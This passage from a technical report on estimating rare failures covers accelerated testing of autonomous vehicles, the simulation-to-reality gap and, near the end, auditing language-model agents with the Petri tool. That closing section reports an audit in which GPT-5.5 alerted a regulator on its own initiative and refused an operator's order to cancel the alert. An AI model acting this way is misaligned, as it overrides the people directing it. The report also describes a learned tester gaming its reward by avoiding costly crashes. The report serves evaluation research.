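| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
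| 3 | 3.32 | 4 (failure) | 4.23 |

About 59% of the cases drawn with the final mean fail. About 450 cases drawn this way would give a standard error of 10%, whereas random testing would need 3.2 million. Even counting the 1,000 cases for each of the three rounds, this is roughly a thousandfold reduction. Reductions this large are not typical, because real tests have many parameters and rarely have a single, neatly placed failure region.

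### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a new distribution. It breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) does for faults in communication networks. If every failure must first pass levels 1 to k, then

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given level k)

The tester runs a batch of random cases and sets the first level so that 10% of them reach it, then copies those cases to refill the batch and varies the copies at random. In a simulation over time, the tester can restart each copy from the moment the run reached the level, with new random events from then on. For cases fixed at the start, the tester makes small random changes, accepts them at rates that preserve the operating distribution, and rejects any that drop the case below the level. Engineers usually call this second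 version subset simulation. The tester repeats the process until enough cases fail.

With the crosswind, the levels would be 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, and 32% of the cases above the last level would exceed 4:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.32 ≈ 0.000032

If each batch has 1,000 cases and the tester keeps the top 100, this takes about 4,600 runs. The standard error would be about 20% of the estimate if the varied copies were independent, and somewhat larger in practice because many of them descend from the same few cases. A random sample of 4,600 cases would have an 86% chance of containing no failures.

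Both methods need a score that shows how close each run came to failure. If the simulator reports only whether a run failed, there is no top 10% to select. The score can also mislead, because a case that looks safe until the moment it fails may never pass the first level. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling for systems with several separate failure regions.

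### Learning from weaker versions of the model

Uesato and colleagues had no such score. They tested models that had learned to drive a simulated racing car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. A failure was a collision with a wall or the humanoid's head dropping below 0.7 metres. The tester could choose only the starting conditions, which were the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose. In the median case, the trained humanoid failed once in 110,000 runs. Training it had taken about 300,000 runs, so collecting a few hundred failures to train a tester would have taken far more.

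Uesato and colleagues collected failures from earlier versions of the model they were testing. A model fails often while it is still learning, and developers can record every starting condition and outcome without extra work. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the model's actions. They then used the network to predict the finished model's chance of failure.

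To estimate the failure probability, the tester draws starting conditions from the operating distribution, keeps each with probability √f̂, where f̂ is the predicted chance of failure, and runs the simulator only on those it keeps. Each failure counts as 1/√f̂, and the tester multiplies the average over these runs by the mean of √f̂ over the operating distribution. Computing that mean takes little compute because it requires only the predictor. If the predictor is ten times too high everywhere, the error cancels out. The predictor therefore needs to learn only which starting conditions are riskier than others, which is why data from weaker versions of the system can work.

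The figures below are numbers of simulator runs. Those for finding a failure are medians over five models.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Driving: estimate the failure probability | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure probability | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

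The savings are much smaller for estimation than for search, because a search needs only one bad starting condition, while an estimate has to cover all of them. Including the time to train the predictor, finding a failure was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The standard for estimates was also loose, since each method only had to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. Uesato and colleagues measured the true rate with 5 million random runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, which makes this one of the better-checked results in the field.

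The estimates also helped to choose between models. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training and found that the latest version was not always the safest. After 500,000 runs of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. Using the predictor, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

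The method depends on earlier versions of the model failing in similar ways to the finished one. If the finished model has a new weakness, the predictor may rate the starting conditions that trigger it as safe, and with a limited number of test runs the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing in parallel and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. An outside assessor would also need the training records, which the developer may not want to share.

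### Dense reinforcement learning for road traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes the best-known speed-up in this field. Its tester controls the traffic around a self-driving car. Most of the time, the other vehicles all behave as human drivers do in recorded data. At selected moments, the tester picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and raises the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The remaining vehicles keep their natural behaviour, so their ratios are exactly 1 and don't affect the weight. This largely avoids multiplying many ratios.

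A neural network learns how much to raise that probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of causing as many crashes as possible, because what the traffic does at a typical moment rarely affects whether there will be a crash. Feng and colleagues removed those moments, which made up 99.3% of the time steps, from the training data and joined up the rest. With the remaining "dense" data, the tester learned to cause crashes.

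For estimation, Feng and colleagues gave the tester a penalty for each crash that grew with the crash's weight, so that the reward would be highest when the estimate's variance was lowest. But if the tester gathers its own training data, it can avoid penalties by no longer producing the crashes that are hardest to measure. The variance then appears low, and the estimated crash rate is too low. They demonstrated this underestimate and avoided it by gathering the data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

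They claim that their tester is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than random testing in simulated natural traffic. They measured speed by the number of tests needed for a confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate.

| Setting | Random testing | Learned tester | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
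| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

The baseline for the two-lane highway is sound. For a crash probability p, a 90% interval of that width takes about 30/p random tests, or 190 million at the measured rate of 1.58 crashes in 10 million tests. Feng and colleagues also ran over 230 million random tests there and got a matching crash rate. The evidence for a 100,000-fold reduction is weaker because it comes only from the track tests, for which the researchers simplified the traffic models to keep the number of laps manageable. The simulation results support a reduction of about 1,000 to 2,000 times. These figures exclude the training of the tester, which took a cluster with 500 processor cores, and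 none of them compares the method with another accelerated one.

In the two-lane tests, uneven weights also raised the number of tests needed about tenfold. The tester caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic did. If every crash had had the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, but 91,000 were needed.

### Recent successors

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for outside assessors based on this work. Its simulated drivers sometimes overlook one of the six nearest vehicles, and the researchers adjust the rates of such errors until the simulated mix of crashes resembles police records. The tester then makes the most dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and reweights the results to compensate. The text describes mixing natural behaviour with dangerous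 manoeuvres, but the printed formula leaves out the natural part. Taken literally, the formula would give zero probability to any manoeuvre that the tester's built-in crash predictor rates as harmless, so the estimate could miss failures peculiar to the car under test.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applied the test to Autoware, an open-source driving system. About 3,500 laps of a simulated urban track gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. In the same simulator, human-like traffic crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is encouraging, but it is not fully independent evidence because the researchers had tuned the simulated drivers' errors to crash statistics. The test gave Autoware the true positions of other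 vehicles instead of making it detect them, so the estimate leaves out perception errors.

With a crash rate this high, random testing would have needed about 10,000 simulated miles to match the precision Feng and colleagues achieved. For a system about as safe as a human driver, the same calculation gives 10 million miles, so accelerated testing matters more there.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a stronger system, a commercial self-driving truck on which random testing found no failures. Adaptive stress testing found some, and so did a method that trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to produce failures. This is evidence that learned testers work on more than simple academic driving programs.

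*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a fast approximation of a slow simulator to decide where to sample. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a bound that holds for a finite number of runs, whereas the usual confidence interval is reliable only when the sample is large. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* summarises the procedure as "find, target, certify", which means locating the likely failure region, concentrating the tests there, and then certifying the resulting probability.

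### How an estimate can mislead

An estimate can be wrong even when its confidence interval is narrow. Suppose a tester never tries clear weather and splits 100,000 drives evenly between rain and fog. The tester's estimate will be close to 0.000298, which misses 23% of the risk. The 95% interval will run from about 0.00026 to 0.00034, which excludes the true value of 0.000388.

The same thing can happen even if q is never zero. Suppose the car in the crosswind example also leaves its lane in winds below −4, but the score used in the search increased only with wind from the other side. The true failure probability is then twice as high. A bell curve never reaches zero, so the estimate is still unbiased in theory. But the chance of drawing a wind below −4 from the final q is about one in 10 quadrillion, so in practice every estimate will be half the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative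 Unalignment* (2026), which studies language models, calls this problem "under-coverage".

A few heavy weights can also distort the result. In 10,000 drives with the mostly-fog mix, there would be about 500 collisions in fog and six in rain, but an 82% chance of none in clear weather. Most estimates would therefore be too low. A single clear-weather collision would raise the estimate to about 0.00075, nearly twice the true value. Engineers can detect this with the effective number of failures:

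(the sum of w)² / (the sum of w²)

The 507 failures, including the clear-weather collision, are equivalent to only 2.7 equally weighted failures. Leaving out that collision raises the effective number to about 13, so the check gives a better result when the estimate has missed a whole condition.

| Check | Unseen type of failure | A few dominant weights | Wrong operating distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
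| Effective number of failures | Misses it | Catches it once a heavy failure has turned up | Misses it |
| Average weight over all cases, including safe ones | Shows how much of operation the tester skipped | Sometimes catches it | Misses it |
| Drawing some cases from the operating distribution | Catches it only if the failures are fairly common | Limits the weights | Misses it |
| Repeating the estimate with a different tester or score | Often catches it | Often catches it | Misses it |
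| Comparing simulated conditions with field records | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the records are good |

The average weight should be 1 if the tester covers the whole operating distribution. It is 0.1 for the tester that skips clear weather, which means that 90% of operation is missing. This may be harmless, because an efficient tester also skips safe cases, but the average doesn't show whether the skipped cases contain failures.

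If a tenth of all cases come from the operating distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This limit prevents the worst distortions but gives little protection against missing very rare failures. In the crosswind example, 1,000 cases from the operating distribution would have a 3% chance of revealing the failures on the other side. A second tester with a different score would be more likely to find them.

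None of the checks on weights can detect a wrong operating distribution. If fog occurred in 0.2% of drives instead of 0.1%, and clear weather were less common by the same amount, the failure probability would be 0.000488, about a quarter higher. Engineers can test how much this matters by recalculating the weights with other plausible values of P, without rerunning the simulator. An error in the simulator is harder to find, because it can change which cases fail.

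## Whether a failure in simulation would happen in the world

Reweighting can correct for how often a tester tried each case, but not for errors in how the simulator represents the case. Such errors can produce spurious failures, which occur in the simulator but would not occur in the real world. For example, a rendering fault might make a pedestrian's dark coat blend into the road, so that the simulated car hits someone a real camera would have picked up clearly. Simulator errors can also lead to missed failures, which would occur in the real world but which no setting of the simulator produces. If the same simulator leaves out the glare that blinds real cameras in low sun, testers can't use it to find the collisions that glare causes.

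Failures that happen only in simulation waste engineers' time, and retraining a model to avoid them may make it worse on real roads. Real failures that the simulation misses are more dangerous because they don't appear in the test results.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a literature survey, defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. It notes that failures found in simulation may carry over only partially to a physical vehicle. It also finds that researchers use "fidelity", "realism" and "validity" inconsistently, so a claim that a simulator is realistic may refer to its graphics, physics or traffic.

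### Why a learned tester finds the simulator's faults

A learned tester earns the same reward whether a failure comes from the model or from the simulator. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cases ends in a spurious failure, caused by the simulator, and another 1 in 1,000 in a genuine one. About half of the failures that random testing finds will be spurious. But if the spurious failures all lie in one broad region, such as a band of sun angles, and the genuine ones are scattered, a learned tester will probably find that region first. It will then continue testing there, because small changes to a failed case keep producing failures, and nearly all the failures it reports could be spurious.

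The safeguards in earlier sections don't rule out failures caused by faults in the simulator. Adaptive stress testing penalizes unlikely disturbances, but a rendering fault may cause a failure at an ordinary sun angle. Requiring a failure to persist under small changes removes flukes, but a failure caused by a simulator fault can persist too.

### The transfer condition and the bound

Ruiz and colleagues express their condition for learning from a simulated failure, that its real counterpart very probably has a similar loss, as a formula:

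P( |L(simulated case) − L(real case)| < ε ) > θ

where ε is small and θ is close to 1. They call this a moderately strong assumption and support it with the planted-weakness experiment. Some simulated cases, such as the face at the limit on every parameter, may have no counterpart at all.

Even a high θ gives little assurance about failures, because failures are rare. In this invented example, the simulator and the real world agree on 99% of 100,000 cases:

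| | Fails in the real world | Passes in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 100 | 500 |
| Passes in the simulator | 500 | 98,900 |

Only 100 of the 600 simulated failures (17%) would also happen in the world, and the simulator misses 500 of the 600 real failures. The condition describes cases drawn at random, but a tester deliberately picks cases from the top row.

Ruiz and colleagues also cite a bound from research on domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another. In words, it is

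real error rate < simulated error rate + d₁ + difference in labelling

The last term covers cases where the correct answer differs between simulation and reality, and should be small. The term d₁, the variation divergence, measures how different the two distributions of images are. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images. If a program can always tell rendered faces from photographs, the set of all rendered faces has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other, so d₁ is 2. The upper bound on the real error rate is then more than 200%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

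A tighter bound would still only compare averages. In the table, the simulated and real error rates are both exactly 0.6%, even though five out of six simulated failures are spurious. A single failure found in simulation has almost no effect on the average. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that the bound compares overall risk, while they want to draw conclusions about individual examples.

### Realistic images from simulated labels

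One way to check a simulator's graphics is to compare the model's results on real and synthetic images with the same content. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, did this for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person or one of 16 other classes. They fed the label maps of real street scenes to vid2vid, a generator that turns such maps into realistic video, so each real frame had a synthetic counterpart with the same layout.

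If the network's scores on the twins rise and fall together, engineers can run label maps from a simulator through the same generator to test the network on new scenes in the same visual style as the twins. This largely removes the simulator's graphics as a source of error, though its traffic and physics could still be wrong.

The score was intersection over union, which is the area that both the network and the label map assign to a class, divided by the area that either assigns to it. For cars and people, the correlation between real and synthetic scores was 0.7, which Rosenzweig and colleagues call surprisingly strong. Averaged over all classes, the image-by-image correlation was only 0.40 on 500 frames, and 0.46 on 15,000 frames whose label maps other networks had produced. At 0.46, the synthetic score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the real one, so a bad result on one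 synthetic image is weak evidence of a bad result on the matching real image.

Rosenzweig and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish real inputs from synthetic ones using the network's output. Its accuracy was high, and on average even higher when it was given only the network's errors. This is a problem for learned testing, which searches for those errors.

The network scored 0.196 on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator that were put through the same generator, about 0.07 below its score on the synthetic twins of the 500 frames. The CARLA scenes may have been harder, or the generator may have worked poorly on CARLA's label maps. The scenes have no real twins that could show which explanation is right. In one published example, the generator produced an artefact shaped almost like a stop sign.

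### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

Detailed simulators leave out less of the world but run slowly. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, search a cheap simulator first and then look for a similar failure in a detailed one. Simply replaying the same disturbances may not work, because small differences between the simulators can turn a collision into a near miss. They therefore use the backward algorithm, which learns from a single example:

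1. Find a failure in the cheap simulator and replay its disturbances in the detailed one.
2. Start the detailed simulation ten steps before the end of that run, and train the tester to cause a failure from there.
3. Once it succeeds, start four steps earlier and train again.
4. If it reaches the training limit at a starting point without a failure, move on to an earlier one anyway.
5. After five such moves in a row, reject the failure as spurious.

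Training near the end of the run keeps the early attempts short, so the method can reject many spurious failures with little computation. The tester may also depart from the original run, which lets it find a similar but not identical failure.

The test case was a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The simple simulator differed from the detailed one in one way each time. In the "started fresh" column, the tester for the detailed simulator began untrained, and in the next column it began with what it had learned in the simple simulator.

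| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, started fresh | Detailed steps, training carried over | Detailed simulator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 44,800 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 46,800 |
| No filter to smooth noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 44,800 |
| No simulated laser sensor | 100,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 135,000 |

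Whether this saves time depends on how much faster steps run in the simpler simulator. In the third row, a fresh start used 112,000 simple steps to save 26,200 detailed ones, so it saves time only if a simple step takes less than 23% as long as a detailed one. That is likely with industrial simulators. Koren and colleagues also tried NVIDIA's detailed simulator, DriveSim, where 4,060 steps took ten hours. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take over four days.

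The rejection rule can be wrong. Koren and colleagues saw several cases in which a tester with carried-over training found no failure in the detailed simulator, but an untrained tester did. An engineer who used only the first tester would have rejected a failure that the detailed simulator can produce. Koren and colleagues advise running the search again from scratch when the first tester finds no failure.

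The search may miss failures that exist only in the detailed simulator, because it starts from failures found in the less detailed one. Koren and colleagues accept this limitation when the goal is to find an instructive failure, but warn that it could lead to a serious underestimate of the failure probability.

### Predicting when two simulators agree

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) choose between a fast simulator and a detailed one for each driving scenario. They first ran 592 scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would agree on pass or fail. During an evolutionary search, a new scenario runs in the fast simulator if the predicted chance of agreement exceeds 80%, and in the detailed one otherwise.

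The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for the other, FrenetiX. In almost all the scenarios where they agreed, the system passed. Only 1.7% of scenarios produced a failure in both simulators. The simulators disagreed on at least 21.5% of scenarios, so at most about 7% of those that produced a failure in either simulator did so in both. These results from real software show the same pattern as the invented table.

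Sorokin and colleagues counted only failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator. By this count, the method found more failures than testing in the detailed simulator alone did in the same time.

| Scenario | Detailed simulator alone | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the car (Autoware Mini) | 76 | 247 |
| Slower vehicle cuts in (Autoware Mini) | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a highway (FrenetiX) | 16 | 44 |

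The SimFusion paper attributes the improvement to the classifier. However, SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that picked the simulator at random. If those percentages apply to the averages in the table, mixing the two simulators accounts for about 70% of the gain.

SimFusion's results on missed failures are less reassuring. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the more detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario 20% failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did. An engineer who wanted to rely on the passes would have to rerun many of them.

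Other researchers have run each scenario in several detailed simulators to filter out failures that appear in only one. This multiplies the computation required, and it can discard a real failure that only one of the simulators models properly. It also can't detect a fault that all the simulators share, such as leaving out camera glare.

### Failures replayed on a test track

The most direct check is to recreate a simulated failure physically. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a full-size car running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They built a digital copy of the test track from laser scans and photographs, then simulated 1,294 random cases, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and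 how long they paused. About 2% were unsafe, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

The track tests covered seven cases: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe ones, and two clearly safe. A motorized platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Setup took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

Five of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation were also safe. These results are encouraging but imprecise. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval for five in eight would be 24% to 91%, and those eight runs came from only two simulated failures. The researchers also left out a group of unsafe cases in which the pedestrian set off late, because the track equipment could not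 easily reproduce them.

The car's recordings showed why it failed, which a count of matching outcomes would not. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it planned badly, alternating between giving way and trying to pass. In the remaining run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

### Repeated runs and unstable simulations

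The same case could turn out very differently from one track run to the next. In one of the safe cases, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. In another, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation, but on the track it was 1.94 metres in one run and more than 5.7 metres in the other two.

Simulated runs varied as well. Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times with identical settings, using the pedestrian's actual timing from the track. The simulator was deterministic, so the differences must have come from Apollo or its link to the simulator. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, the worst deviation between two paths in space or time. It averaged 1.1 to 3.7 metres or seconds between repeated simulations, and 5.1 to 10.9 between the simulations and the track.

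If engineers could show that a real run never deviates from its simulation by more than a distance δ, a simulated safety margin larger than δ would guarantee safety on the road. The largest simulated margin in the seven cases, 3.45 metres beyond the 2.5-metre limit, was less than the smallest average deviation between simulated and track runs, so simulation could not guarantee safety in any of them.

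A tester that runs each case only once can mistake a random glitch for a real failure. Suppose 10,000 safe cases each have a 0.1% chance of failing because of a timing glitch. Running each case once will produce about ten failures. If engineers then repeat those ten cases five times each, each case has only about a 0.5% chance of failing again, so the repeats will show that nearly all of the failures were glitches.

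A case that fails in only some runs may still matter. If the variation comes from the driving system, it will also occur in the car. Fremont and colleagues suggest that large variation between runs could itself be a sign of a weakness. Engineers should therefore report how often a case fails over repeated runs instead of discarding every case that sometimes passes.

### Counting reproduced failures with a model car

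*Mind the Gap!* (2021) reports a much larger comparison, using a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track and a digital copy of both. The researchers trained two versions of each of three lane-keeping networks, one on simulated images and one on real images. All six versions could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

The researchers then altered the camera images during driving, both in the simulator and on the real car. Some alterations were standard corruptions such as blur, noise or artificial fog, at five strengths. Others were adversarial, which means an algorithm designed a faint pattern to push the network's steering to one side. Leaving the track counted as a failure, even if the car recovered.

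The study emphasizes that in nearly 60% of settings, outcomes had the same severity in simulation and in the physical world, but this figure includes settings where nothing went wrong. The share of simulated failures that also occurred physically is more useful for deciding whether to believe a simulated failure. The table below gives this share, calculated from the published counts. For corruptions, it is approximate because the study's tables differ by a few cases.

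| Study and type of case | Simulated failures that also failed physically | Simulated passes that failed physically |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues: random pedestrian crossings | 5 of 8 runs | 1 of 15 runs |
| *Mind the Gap!*: corrupted images | about 180 of 197 | 25 of 86 |
| *Mind the Gap!*: adversarial patterns | 22 of 32 | 0 of 4 |

About 91% of the simulated failures with corrupted images also occurred on the real car. But the real car failed in 72% of all corrupted settings, so even settings picked at random would have matched about 72% of the time. The experiment also added the same kinds of digital blur and fog to the simulated and real images, so it doesn't show whether a simulator can reproduce real fog. The simulator missed many failures, since the real car left the track in 29% of the settings where the simulated car passed.

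With adversarial patterns, 69% of simulated failures also occurred on the real car. One network failed in eight simulated settings but in none of the corresponding real ones. These results fit the concern about learned testers, since an algorithm designed the patterns to make the network fail. The researchers attribute the difference to real images being noisier and more varied, which makes the patterns less effective. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the simulated and real cars ran separately trained networks.

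The study seems to go too far in concluding that engineers can reliably test adversarial attacks in simulation alone because no attack was worse on the real car. Only four adversarial settings passed in simulation, and one network already had the worst possible score in every simulated attack, so it could not have scored worse on the real car. Ten of the 32 simulated failures did not happen on the real car.

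Neither study used a tester that learned to control a simulator. The adversarial patterns come closest, but there were only 36 such settings. It is therefore still largely unknown how often failures found by a learned tester would recur in the physical world.

Engineers who can run only a few physical tests can use the model's uncertainty to choose them. In *Mind the Gap!*, 86 corrupted settings passed in simulation, but 25 of them failed on the real car. Testing only the 42 settings in which the network had been least certain of its steering would have caught 21 of those 25 failures (84%) with about half the physical tests. After a learned test, a team could repeat the reported failures on the physical system and also try the passes where the model was least certain.

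### Where the gap comes from

*Exiting the Simulation* (2022), a review of research on self-driving cars, describes two checks that engineers can make without staging a crash. They can compare how the car's perception performs on rendered and real scenes, and they can test whether its steering and braking have the same effect in the simulator as on the road. If either check shows a large difference, a simulated collision is weak evidence that the car would crash on the road.

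The model car's steering commands had statistically similar distributions in the simulator and on the track, but its positions in the lane did not. The real car followed a more jagged path, perhaps because of noisier images or the delay between a command and the movement of the wheels. Checking only the steering commands would have led to the conclusion that the simulator was accurate, so both checks are necessary.

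*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares pure simulation, two hybrid methods that connect physical hardware to a simulation, and real driving. Differences in perception contributed more to the gaps in behaviour than differences in how the vehicle moved, which gives a team with a limited budget a reason to improve the simulated sensors before the simulated vehicle physics. Mixed reality, the hybrid method that combines real and simulated elements, reproduced real failures better than pure simulation or the other hybrid on every measure.

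These comparisons mostly start from simulated cases, so they can miss failures that the simulator cannot produce. To look for those, engineers can reconstruct recorded incidents, such as crashes, in the simulator, run the same version of the software and see whether it fails again. If the simulator reproduces 20 out of 20 incidents, they can be 95% confident that it would reproduce at least 86% of similar ones. This check would still miss kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.

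### Simulators learned from video

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what a vehicle's or robot's sensors will pick up next, given what it does, whereas programmers write the physics of a conventional simulator by hand. The self-driving car company Waymo adopted a learned simulator called the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Engineers can control what the car does, arrange the road and other road users, and describe conditions such as the weather in words. The simulator also produces lidar data, the distance measurements from a car's laser scanner, and can turn a dashcam or phone video into a simulation.

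This could reduce both types of error. Images learned from recordings may contain glare, dirt and reflections that a programmer would leave out. Converting dashcam videos also lets the company test the software on incidents that never happened to its own cars. Waymo uses the model for situations its cars rarely or never encounter, such as a tornado, an elephant or snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

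Accounts of the launch call the model realistic but give no figures for how often a failure in it would also occur on the road. The earlier comparison of 13 image generators showed that a realistic appearance is weak evidence that simulated failures would also occur in the world.

A learned simulator is probably least reliable for rare events, because its training examples will include far more ordinary traffic than elephants on a highway. It may have learned from general video what an elephant looks like, but hardly anyone has recorded how an elephant appears to a car's laser scanner or reacts to a braking car. An engineer can check and correct the elephant's weight and speed in a conventional simulator, but a learned simulator has no such settings.

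Collisions are a particular problem because recorded drives contain very few. A network trained on these drives might make a pedestrian step aside or disappear at the last moment, and the tester would then miss a real collision. The network could also cause false failures by producing impossible movements when the car does something that recorded drivers rarely did. A learned tester would tend to find these errors because it can be rewarded for them.

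Validating the simulator on ordinary driving would reveal little about whether its failures would happen in the world, because high average accuracy can hide errors on rare cases in a simulator, as it can in the model being tested. A better check is to keep some recorded rare events out of the simulator's training data, start the simulator from the moments before each one, and compare what it generates with what happened. Such recordings are usually few, so the result will have a wide margin of error.

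Robotics researchers use video models in a similar way. The robot's control program receives a generated image and chooses a movement, then the video model generates the next images. At the end, a person or another model judges whether the robot completed its task. Researchers don't have to set up the objects for every trial, but errors can build up because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. If every step has a 1% chance of introducing an error that affects the result, 39% of 50-step runs will contain at least one.

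Engineers can validate such a test by comparing the success rates of several control programs in generated video with their success rates on a real robot. If the programs rank in the same order in both, engineers can use the video model to choose among them. They still can't assume that a particular generated failure would happen on the real robot, for the same reason that matching error rates did not help in the invented table.

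Engineers can also run a learned test on the simulator itself. *Where World Models Break* looks for reproducible prediction errors, and its method could identify conditions to exclude before anyone tests a car or robot in the simulator. But the method needs a reference to determine which predictions are wrong. A conventional physics simulator or a real trial can supply one for a pushed block, but there may be none for an elephant on a highway.

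## Testing language-model agents in simulated environments

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending emails. Before release, developers want to know whether it would deceive its users, sabotage their work or help someone commit a crime. A simulator for these tests has to supply simulated people, documents and software. Programmers would need a long time to write these for every scenario, so developers have another language model generate them during the test.

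The best-known tool of this kind is Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model acts as both tester and simulator, and another, the judge, scores the transcript. The parts correspond to those of a driving test:

| Part of the test | Simulated driving | Petri |
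|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A physics and graphics program | The tester, which writes the users' messages, the files and the tools' output |
| Simulator parameters | Weather, road layout, starting positions | The scenario, the standing instructions to the agent and its list of tools |
| Disturbance | A pedestrian changes direction | The next user message or tool result |
| Failure | A collision | A judge's score above a chosen level |
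| Operating distribution | Traffic records | None that developers agree on |

### One audit from instruction to score

A Petri test, or audit, starts with a seed instruction, a short text in which a researcher describes the scenario and the behaviour to look for. The tester uses this to write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model under test receives before the conversation, and to define some tools. The tools do not exist, so when the model calls one, the tester invents the result. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that rebuilding an earlier evaluation this way took about 15 minutes, compared with more than an afternoon by hand.

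Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe an audit of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model:

1. The system prompt put the model in charge of monitoring emissions at a power station and told it to "act boldly". It had tools for reading data and one for sending alerts, including to the regulator.
2. The model looked through the records. The tester supplied excessive emissions, postponed repairs and a report showing that the station had given the regulator false figures.
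3. The model alerted the regulator. The tester, now playing the superintendent, ordered it to cancel the alert, and it refused. It obeyed the same order from the regional director.
4. The tester announced that another false report would go out within an hour and told the model to "take appropriate action". The model sent a second alert.

A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deception, sycophancy and unrequested drastic action. Ahlqvist and colleagues convert a score x to (x − 1)/9, so a 7 becomes 0.67. People may disagree about whether GPT-5.5 failed here. Anthropic holds that current models should not generally report wrongdoing on their own initiative, because they often have limited information and misunderstand it.

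The entire state of the simulation is text, so a Petri tester can normally return to any earlier point by deleting everything after it and trying a different message. But the simulation can contradict itself. *SynthTools* (2025) measured how well a language model imitates software tools and found 86% of its responses correct in stress tests. If errors were independent, a run of 20 such responses would have a 5% chance of being entirely correct, though ordinary requests are probably easier to simulate. The tester also invents a different environment on every run. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes repeated audits of one scenario hard to compare.

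### Testers that adapt within a conversation

Petri's tester chooses each message based on the previous answers, but it starts over with each seed instruction. Researchers must carry any lessons from one audit to the next themselves, by reading the transcripts and rewriting the seeds.

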